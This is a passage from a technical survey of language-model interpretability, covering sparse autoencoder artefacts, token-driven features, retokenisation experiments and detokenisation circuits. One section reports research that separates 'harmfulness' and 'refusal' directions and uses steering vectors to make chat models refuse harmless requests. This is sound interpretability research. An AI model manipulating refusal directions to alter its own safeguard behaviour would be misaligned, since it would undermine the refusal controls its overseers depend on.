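The dominant direction also makes SAEs harder to reproduce. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting values. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in another. They found that many different sets of features can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, so each training run produces a different set.

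*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, excluded the BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from its training data. This precaution works better for some models than others. Excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because Qwen also has massive activations at later positions.

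As a more general remedy, Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested.

Large differences in vector length can also cause problems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that on tokens with long vectors, most of the limited number of features a standard SAE can activate come from a group that responds mainly to length. The paper proposes scoring features by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

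### Checks before analysis

A few checks catch most of these problems:

- Print the first few token IDs and compare them with the model's expected format. Gemma needs one BOS token and Qwen3-4B has none. This also reveals a doubled BOS token.
- If the expected format is unclear, measure the loss on ordinary text with and without the BOS token. A much higher loss without it means that the model depends on it.
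- Plot the length of the vector at every position in several layers. Excluding position 1 is not enough if a full stop or a second BOS token also has massive activations.
- Leave the sink out of averages and SAE training data, but keep it in the model's input. Removing it from the input changes the activations everywhere else.
- Check for infinite values. Activations in Gemma 3 can exceed the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store, and one infinite value makes the whole average infinite.

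### Chat-template tokens as measuring points

The template tokens at the end of a chat prompt are the same in every conversation, but their activations depend on the user's message because attention can copy information from it. Researchers often record activations at the last of these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this position gives different results from the end of the user's message.

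Zhao and colleagues studied harmful and harmless requests in three chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token after it. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so typical examples can't show whether a vector represents the harm or the coming refusal. The researchers therefore looked at harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

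At each position and layer, they averaged the vectors of refused harmful requests, and separately those of answered harmless requests. They then scored the vector h of each exception:

score = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for answered harmless)

A positive score means that the vector is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows which group the exceptions were closer to on average.

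| Request | At the last token of the instruction | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activation vectors group mainly by whether the request is harmful, but at the end of the template they group mainly by whether the model will refuse. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

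The results for individual requests were less clear. Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier from the activations at the end of the instruction. Among harmful requests that the model had answered, it correctly identified 93.9% as harmful for Llama-2, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. It was more accurate on harmless requests that the model had refused, correctly identifying 100% for Llama-2, 78.5% for Llama-3 and 91.6% for Qwen2.

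To test whether these differences affect behaviour, the researchers turned them into steering vectors. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average activation for refused requests minus the average for answered ones, at the last template token. Adding either vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were also nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2.

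Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have different effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", which suggests that it changed how the model judged the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The other models gave similar results.

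This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence about where the model uses them, because Zhao and colleagues added each vector to every token of the instruction, not just at the position where they had measured it.

Massive activations could also affect the activations recorded at the end of the instruction. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in Llama-2-7B-Chat at the first full stop or line break, so if a one-sentence instruction ends with a full stop, the recorded position may have them. A difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless test sets would then look like a difference in harmfulness. The punctuation difference would not explain why steering changed the models' answers, and researchers can rule out this problem by comparing the lengths of the vectors.

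The token position a researcher chooses determines which variable they measure. Earlier studies often took a direction from the last template token and interpreted it as harmfulness. According to Zhao and colleagues, that direction mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

Averaging over the whole prompt doesn't avoid the choice. In the chat format described earlier, the template takes up at least seven tokens and "Hi there!" only about three, so most of the average comes from template positions.

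"The last token" is too vague for another researcher to repeat the measurement. It can mean the last token of the user's message, the marker that closes the user's turn, or the last token of the header that opens the assistant's turn. Templates differ in length, so counting back a fixed number of positions can land on the message in one model and on a marker in another. It is safer to locate the position by its role in the template, decode the token there to confirm it, and report both the role and the token.

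## Sparse autoencoder features that track single tokens

Unlike the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder isn't limited to vocabulary entries, so it can have one feature for a word or idea that has no token of its own. But many features respond mainly to one token or a few similar ones. A feature that is active throughout worked solutions to mathematics problems may track the reasoning, or it may only respond to words like "wait" and "so".

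### How an SAE reconstructs an activation

For an activation vector a, the encoder computes the feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction â:

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. A widely used set of SAEs for the smallest GPT-2, known as RES-JB, has 24,576 features per layer for vectors of 768 numbers. In the standard version, training minimises

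‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The second term penalises feature activation, so only a few features are active at any position. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

### Why common tokens dominate the loss

A sparse autoencoder's loss is an average over token positions, so a common token contributes far more training examples than a rare idea. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, counted short token sequences in a large web corpus and found that many occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence.

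This imbalance matters more because, in GPT-2, the last three tokens alone usually produce an activation close to the one from the full text, even in later layers. A feature for a common token or short sequence therefore removes some error at many positions. As expected, Dooms and Wilhelm found that the RES-JB SAEs reconstruct more common tokens more accurately and with fewer features. Leaving the first position out of the training data doesn't correct this imbalance.

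Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity adds a second bias. They model an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and a component that varies with the wording and steps of the argument and spreads over many directions.

Suppose the cue and the variable part both have strength 1, and the variable part spreads evenly over 100 directions, so its typical size in each direction is only 0.1. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every coordinate by 0.3 leaves the cue at 0.7 but sets almost all the others to zero. By Ma and colleagues' formula, less than 0.3% of the variable part's squared length survives on average. The calculation assumes that the variable part has no preferred directions, but a real SAE could learn features for common combinations. The result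 therefore shows why cues are easy to represent, but not that SAEs can't represent reasoning.

### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm tested how many features respond to single tokens by giving GPT-2 each token in its vocabulary on its own, after a BOS token. In layer 8, 76% of the RES-JB features activated on at least one token. Some of the other 24% may respond to pairs of tokens.

To free features from this work, they added a table L to the decoder, with one vector for each vocabulary entry:

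â = W_dec f + b_dec + L[t]

Here t is the token at the current position. Its vector in the table starts as half the activation the model produces when that token directly follows BOS, and training then adjusts it. The table supplies what is typical of the token, so the features reconstruct the difference that context makes. The encoder doesn't use the table, so researchers compute feature activations as before.

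In layer 8 of GPT-2, the new SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the new SAEs' features responded strongly to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored small samples of features from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), blind to which SAE each came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for standard SAEs, although a mistake had left the table in the new standard SAEs at its starting values.

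The table covers only the current token. At the end of " autoregressive", it supplies a vector for "oregressive" but nothing for " aut", so the SAE may still need a feature for the whole word. The tokeniser influences which words still need their own features. Among the first 25 features of one of the new SAEs, Dooms and Wilhelm found several that respond to word pieces or two-token sequences, and only one with a general theme, which was film plots.

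### What the percentages count

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. They took the 20 strongest activating tokens for each feature and applied three criteria:

- The highest activation exceeds the second highest by at least 30% of the highest.
- One word fills at least 60% of the 20 places, counting variants such as "Follow" and "followed" as the same word.
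- The top token begins with a space, which excludes word fragments.

Only 364 GPT-2 features met all three criteria. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divided the count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in a single layer. The correct share of all the features they examined is 0.12%. The first layer contains 331 of the 364, or 1.35% of that layer's features.

The count depends heavily on the criteria. Dropping the third criterion raises it from 364 to 4,227. The first criterion also excludes some obvious token features, because a feature that responds equally strongly to "Table" and " table" has no gap between its top two activations.

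For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues examined only the 100 features in the dictionary that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They calculated how much of each feature's total activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. Across the 14 main combinations, 30–78% of the features got more than half their activation from those tokens.

Two other studies measured different properties. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction to find the tokens the feature promotes. They counted features whose top tokens were similar in both spelling and embeddings, and whose effect was concentrated on few tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, looked for features that represent concepts by sampling features at random and collecting ten passages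 that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain.

| Study | Features examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2, layer 8 | No single token activates the feature | 24% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2, all 12 layers | One complete word dominates the strongest activations | 364 features (1.48% of one layer's size) |
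| Ma and colleagues | The 100 features per combination that best separate reasoning text | 30 tokens supply over half the activation | 30–78% |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers | The feature promotes a group of similar tokens | 24% and 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 random features from Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 | Strong activations share a concept | 17.2% |

These results are compatible. Dooms and Wilhelm studied the RES-JB SAEs, as did Cho and colleagues, and in layer 8 only one feature met the strict criteria, while 76% of features passed the loose test. A feature that is weakly active at " recipe" and strongly active throughout passages about cooking would pass the loose test because one token can activate it, but fail the strict criteria because many words activate it more. It might also pass the test for concepts.

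The percentages also can't be added or subtracted across studies. The 82.8% of features that failed Wang and colleagues' test are not all token features, since a feature also fails if its passages have nothing in common. Ma and colleagues' range applies only to features that stand out in reasoning text, which repeats certain phrases often. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one reference layer, so their percentages partly depend on that choice.

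Wang and colleagues doubled the share of concept features, to 34.8%, by averaging the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them with the SAE. A single token has little influence on such an average. But the SAE then gives one set of feature activations for the whole passage, so it can't show at which token a concept appeared.

### The token-insertion control

When a feature is more active in one kind of text, a researcher can test whether a few tokens are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

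1. Find candidate features by comparing the target text with ordinary text. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 extracts of 64 tokens from each and recorded every feature's highest activation in each extract.
2. For each candidate, rank the tokens in the target text by the feature's average activation at them. Do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
3. Insert a few top-ranked tokens into ordinary text. Ma and colleagues put three at the start, scattered them or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted short sequences or included the words that usually come before the token.
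4. Measure the feature's highest activation in each extract with and without the insertion, and calculate the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.
5. Classify the feature by its largest effect across the insertion methods. Ma and colleagues call a feature token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 and weakly token-driven from 0.2, provided the difference is statistically significant. They call the rest context-dependent.

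The table applies this to two invented features that are both more active when a model abandons a plan and tries another.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens in reasoning text | " wait", " Wait", " hmm" | " back", " instead", " other" |
| Average in ordinary text | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average after insertion | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect size d | 1.2 | 0.1 |
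| Result | Fails: token-driven | Passes: context-dependent |

Feature A would respond to "Please wait by the entrance", where nobody is changing a plan. Feature B needs more than its top tokens.

In the 14 main combinations, which covered two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, 45–90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, and 23–66% showed a large effect. In Gemma 2, at most 8% of the candidates showed a large effect from token insertion, so the high rates do not hold for all SAEs.

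The researcher should check the token IDs after insertion, because "wait" and " wait" are different tokens. Ma and colleagues compared the altered extracts with unaltered ones. Inserting equally common but unrelated tokens in the same places would also show whether the feature responds to any disruption. This control matters most for insertions at the start, where a token has little or no context before it. In the one combination for which Ma and colleagues compared methods, inserting tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of features.

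Passing the control doesn't prove that a feature tracks a concept, because it may respond to a longer pattern. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples to 248 features that passed. For each feature, it wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. It found counterexamples for all 248. One feature that was active in step-by-step reasoning also responded strongly to instructions for ironing shirts, because it detected phrases about handling things separately.

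This search is hard for a feature to pass. The language model had up to ten rounds of attempts, with five examples of each kind per round, and a feature that mixes a concept with a style of writing would probably fail. Running the same search on features already known to track a concept would show how often it rejects them, which would help in interpreting the result of zero. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

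Wang and colleagues tested detection without the usual cue words more directly, by removing them from passages in which a model backtracks. Features from passage averages still detected 66% of the cases, while two kinds of token-level SAE detected under 5%. The model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking beyond the cue words, but the token-level features largely missed it.

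### Token features that affect the output

A feature that responds to only one token can still contribute to the model's computation. The word "wait" may itself help a model change its approach, and a model needs to identify the current token to use it. The insertion control can't show whether a feature contributes in this way, because it measures what activates the feature, not what the feature does.

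Cho and colleagues tested the effects of single-token features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and measuring the change in its token's logit. They compared this with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers.

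Cho and colleagues chose these features by how closely their decoder directions matched a token's embedding, and they are a different set from the 364 counted earlier. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the same matrix serves as input embedding and output layer, so removing such a direction should lower that token's logit almost by construction. To control for this, they compared the single-token features with the other features most similar in alignment. The single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested, but few of the comparison features were a close match, especially in Llama.

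The effects were also mostly small. In Gemma-2-2B, with Gemma Scope SAEs, the median change in the token's logit was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.24% if the other logits stay the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. Averages were larger in late layers, so some features had substantial effects that the medians don't reflect.

Liu and Deng found much larger effects for their token features, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 in the layers they tested. They measured each feature on the prompt that activated it most, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active. A token feature can therefore have a strong effect where it is most active and very little effect at most positions.

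The meaning of the logit depends on where the feature is active. If a feature responds to the input token " follow", a lower logit for " follow" at that position only makes a second " follow" less likely, which is little evidence of how the model uses the first one. The measure is more informative for a feature that becomes active just before its token. Liu and Deng's results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that both kinds exist, with features in early layers mostly recognising input tokens and those in late layers mostly promoting output tokens.

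The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the SAE. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with another SAE. Cho and colleagues also report that removing a feature from the Llama SAEs rarely changed its token's rank much, but those SAEs are for different base models, so the cause could be the model, the SAE or both.

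Cho and colleagues' results therefore support the reply's claim that token features can matter, but only for the token's own logit. They don't show that a feature for "wait" contributes to backtracking. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding three of their candidate features to Gemma-3-12B at twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. The features can affect the model's performance, though adding any direction at that strength might disrupt it. A better test would leave "wait" in the text, remove only the feature, and count how often the model still revises its plan.

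## Experiments that split the same text into different tokens

Retokenisation experiments run a model on the same text with canonical and non-canonical tokens. Because the text is the same, any difference in the output must come from the tokens. These experiments can therefore show whether a split causes a change in the model's behaviour, which can't be determined from logs.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* compares the canonical tokens of each text with random non-canonical sequences and with single characters. Jain and colleagues also control how much of a prompt changes. Each canonical token has probability p of being replaced by one of its possible splits, chosen uniformly at random. They leave special tokens and chat-template markers alone, because a damaged template could make the answer worse by itself.

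Splitting the same text into more tokens lengthens the prompt and moves later words to later positions. The model rarely or never saw these token sequences in training, so a poor result may reflect unfamiliar input rather than a general difficulty with split words.

### Rewriting code also changes the text

*TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changes the tokens of computer programs by rewriting the code without affecting what it does. Its rules add a space or change the style of a name, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". In one case the original code contained ".factorial", which the tokeniser splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot changed the tokens to "." and " factorial", and the model's translation of the program into another language went from wrong to correct.

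Li and colleagues applied 24 such rules, one at a time, to tests of bug fixing, summarising and translation in Java and Python. They measured sensitivity, the percentage of changed inputs whose output went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, sensitivity averaged 9.26% for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules. Gains and losses often cancelled out, so average accuracy changed less. The largest drop came from adding a space after every operator in Java, which cut the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 43.15% to 34.88%.

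The rewritten programs differ from the originals in their characters as well as their tokenisation, although the paper describes tokenisation as the only difference. Some of the new forms are also very rare, so a model could do worse on them even if both forms had equally convenient tokens. Li and colleagues found that "( )" appears only 0.14% as often as "()" in Java code on GitHub.

For the largest DeepSeek model, naming rules flipped 10.82% of results when they changed how at least one name split into tokens, and 6.61% when they didn't. This suggests that tokenisation matters, but a long program with many names is more likely to contain such a change, and it may be more fragile for other reasons. Retokenisation would settle whether the tokens are responsible, because it keeps the text ".factorial" the same and gives the model different tokens for it.

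### Models learn to tolerate new splits

Jain and colleagues followed this tolerance through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published snapshots from its pretraining. They took programming problems from the HumanEval test, retokenised them with p = 0.5, and recorded the vector h at the last token of the prompt. The displacement is

x = h(retokenised) − h(canonical)

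They calculated the length of the average displacement, which measures any shift that all the retokenisations share, and the variance around that average. Both shrank substantially over pretraining but did not reach zero. In the final layer, however, the average displacement grew.

That growth is difficult to interpret. The last vector measured differs from the one before it only by the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the coordinates. The displacement is an absolute distance, so it would grow if the learned scaling factors grew, even if the two vectors pointed in more similar directions. Typing errors also produced the same growth, so it isn't specific to tokenisation.

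TokDrift offers some support for a real difference near the output, because it used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the similarity between activations before and after a rewrite started near zero, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last layer. The rewrite changed the text as well as the tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-2 could use retokenised text. They gave it a Wikipedia passage twice, with a note that the two copies were identical. Every token in the first copy was eligible for splitting, and the second copy was canonical. Including the first copy reduced the average surprisal of the canonical passage from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.09, close to the result for a canonical first copy, so the model could match the pieces to the whole tokens almost perfectly. Earlier snapshots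 of the model benefited less from the retokenised copy.

Solving a problem from retokenised text is harder than copying it. For each problem, Jain and colleagues made 150 retokenised prompts at five values of p, added the canonical prompt, and always took the model's most likely output. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k prompts gives a correct answer. If c of n prompts succeed, this is

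pass(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 prompts, pass(1) is 20% and pass(3) is 53%. A rising curve therefore shows only that the successes and failures vary between prompts.

The instruction-tuned OLMo-2 did worse with retokenised prompts than with repeated random sampling from the canonical prompt. The gap was largest on HumanEval and smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More splits led to more failures. With retokenised prompts, the model solved a few programming problems that it missed with ordinary sampling, but some lucky successes are likely across 151 versions of each prompt. Results on the multiple-choice test MMLU are not comparable, because repeated sampling from four letters soon produces the right one.

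Typing errors harmed performance on HumanEval less than retokenisation did. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because visible errors lead the model to try a wider range of solutions. Retokenisation may also do more harm because it can break a selected token into many fragments, whereas a typing error changes one letter of the token and the tokeniser then returns canonical tokens for the new text.

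Stronger models generally also did better on retokenised prompts. Of the models compared on HumanEval, Qwen3-8B's score dropped the least, while the scores of Gemma and Pythia models dropped much more. Instruction tuning sharply improved OLMo-2's results on both standard and retokenised prompts. Tolerance of retokenisation seems to develop along with general ability, even though none of these models was deliberately trained on alternative splits.

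### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used retokenisation to find out how a model combines the pieces of a single word. They chose English words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and split them, for example " table" into " ta" and "ble". The original single token provides a reference for what the model should compute from the pieces. Their main model was Llama2-7B, with a pool of 8,933 words.

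Their measure of success is canonicity, the cosine similarity between two residual stream vectors:

canonicity = (h_split · h_single) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_single‖)

Here h_split is the vector at the last piece of the split word and h_single is the vector at the single token. Busigin and Pinter take both from the second-to-last layer because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. They number layers from zero, so in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the second-to-last is layer 30, and their "layer 1" is the model's second layer.

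When a split has high canonicity, the model tends to behave similarly to how it does with the single token. The table compares the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity to the 20% with the lowest. KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities after the split word differ from those after the single token, and is zero if they are identical.

| | Highest fifth | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
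| Average canonicity | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Same most likely next token | 78% | 24% |
| KL divergence | 0.09 | 1.86 |

Even the vectors of different words are fairly similar, so a canonicity of 0.65 does not mean that the model recovered 65% of the word. When Busigin and Pinter compared badly reconstructed words with the single token of another word that shared a piece, the similarity still averaged about 0.44.

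The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the split falls. These examples are among the most extreme in the pool:

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Bad split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shown" | "sh", "own" | 0.96 | "show", "n" | 0.29 |
| "median" | "med", "ian" | 0.92 | "media", "n" | 0.26 |
| "gender" | "g", "ender" | 0.98 | "ge", "nder" | 0.36 |
| "cried" | "c", "ried" | 0.92 | "cr", "ied" | 0.29 |

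Splitting a word between a verb and its ending can disrupt a model's predictions more than splitting it at a meaningless point. When "shown" was split into "show" and "n", the model's most likely continuation was "ights", as if the "n" had begun the word "nights". When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet". Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" left its predictions almost unchanged.

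### Swapping activations between "poor" and "error"

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a token. They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to measure its effect.

One pair is "poor", split into "po" and "or", and "error", split into "err" and "or". The canonicity of "poor" is 0.91 and that of "error" is 0.48. At the last position both runs start with the same token, "or", so any later difference there must come from the preceding token, and only attention can bring it over. The experiment has four steps:

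1. Run "po" + "or" and save the output of the layer 1 attention at "or".
2. Run "err" + "or", but replace its layer 1 attention output at "or" with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the layer 30 vector at "or" with the vector for the single token "poor".

The input still spells "error", but the result now resembles "poor". Busigin and Pinter express the size of the effect as the share of a gap that the copied vector closes:

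gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term measures similarity to the successful word's single token. Over the 6,409 pairs that share their last token, the average similarity was 0.44 for the failed split, 0.91 for the successful one and 0.69 after patching. This gives (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%. No other single component at any layer had as large an effect on these pairs.

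Patching also raised the share of pairs in which the model's most likely next token matched the prediction for the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. A vector from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%, so the effect depends on which word supplies the vector.

Pairs that share their first token test the other half of the process. When split after "fo", "folder" has a canonicity of 0.94 and "food" has 0.51. The layer 1 attention brings almost the same vector from "fo" in both runs. Copying that vector from one run to the other closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%.

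| Shared token | Example | Layer 1 attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53% | 28% at most, in layer 2 |
| First | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% in layer 1 |

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits a signal from the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The "poor" pairs have the same last token, yet copying an MLP output still moved the result towards the successful word, so that output must also depend on the earlier piece. The "folder" result alone would not prove this, because the MLP's output would differ between "lder" and "od" even if it ignored "fo".

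Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the layer 1 attention output at "cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. The effect is much stronger inside a word, though "the" and "a" may have less influence on what follows than "po" and "err".

Three attention heads account for most of the signal. Copying the output of all three closed 39% of the gap, while head 27 alone closed 17% and the other two together closed 7%. The effect comes from the value vectors the heads copy from the first piece, since changing where they attend made almost no difference. The vectors they add barely align with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053), so attention does not supply that embedding ready-made.

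### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter then split words into up to six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "anticipation" and "participation", which share the ending "ic", "ipa", "tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and looked for the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap between the two words. By that layer, the last position holds most of the information that distinguishes them.

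Two-piece words reached 80% at layer 2, three-piece words at layer 5 and six-piece words at layer 6. The third piece adds three layers, and each further piece adds less than one on average. Distance matters as well as length, since three-piece words that differed in the middle piece instead of the first reached 80% at layer 3.

The middle pieces relay information from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter showed this by putting activations from the failed run into the middle positions of the successful run. The tokens at those positions are the same in both runs, so any drop in canonicity must come from information that had reached them from the first piece. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. For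 longer words, this drop was larger than the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, which suggests that the middle positions can partly compensate for one another.

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but their depth depended on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and similar models add a trained vector for each position. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores by a fixed amount for each token of distance. The table gives the layers at which the models closed 80% of the gap.

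| Positional encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The closest comparison is between GPT-J 6B, which has RoPE, and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has learned positions. Both use GPT-2's tokeniser and were trained on the same text collection, The Pile. For two-piece words, GPT-J needed one layer index and GPT-Neo needed five. The models also differ in size, but size doesn't separate the two groups in the full set of models.

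Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can identify the previous token in one step, while models without relative position must first compute which position comes just before. They have not tested this explanation. The percentages are also not fully comparable across models, because the minimum difference in canonicity within a pair was 0.30 for Llama2-7B and 0.05 for GPT-Neo. The newest of the twelve models, Gemma 2, dates from 2024.

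### Predicting failure at layer 2

If early layers combine the pieces, their activations should reveal whether the attempt has worked. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and for the fifth with the lowest, and took the direction between the averages:

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

A new split's score is the dot product of its vector with d. For Llama2-7B, a successful split scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time when the word stood alone and 97% of the time in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 91% on other words in sentences. Across all twelve models, this rate ranged from 76% to 94% for isolated words and from 86% to 99% in context.

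These figures exclude the middle 60% of splits, which would be harder to classify. Busigin and Pinter made sure that no word appeared in both the training and test data, but different words can end in the same piece. If splits with a final "n" usually fail, the direction could be recognising the "n" rather than measuring whether the model combined the pieces. Testing on endings that never occurred in training would distinguish between these explanations.

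### Evidence from weights alone

Every result so far depends on the prompts the researchers chose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) needed no prompts in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, because they analysed the weights of the smallest GPT-2 without running it.

In the first layer, the input at position i depends only on the token's embedding e_i and the position vector p_i. After normalisation it is

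x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

where σ_i measures the spread of the sum's coordinates. The score that an attention head gives to an earlier position j is, apart from terms that cancel in the softmax,

s_ij = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights, and b comes from the query's bias. Substituting the expression for x gives six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, two mix a token with a position, and two depend only on the earlier token or its position. The term for the two tokens is

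e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

Kamoda and colleagues calculated this score for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". When "iens" was the current token, head 7 scored " sap" highest and "Al", as in "Aliens", second. When " Jackson" was the current token, the top entries were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

To check this more widely, they measured how well each head's scores pick out pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 11 averaged 0.81. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it favours earlier copies of the current token. The " Jackson" example shows that the preferred pairs include names made of whole words, so these heads don't respond only to split words.

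The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together with the token term, they lead head 7 to attend to a recent token that commonly precedes the current one. When Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on real text, head 7 concentrated on nearby positions, as expected from its weights. Head 1 did not, because its tendency to attend to repeated tokens outweighed the effect of position.

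This method shows where a head tends to attend, but not what the rest of the model does with the information. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first layer may contain most of the mechanism in such a small model. Busigin and Pinter's results make that less likely. In GPT-2 Large and XL, the last piece didn't have most of the information it needed until layer 7, though they didn't test the smallest version. The six-term formula also doesn't directly apply to models with RoPE, which have no position vector in the input.

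### Recovering words from single characters

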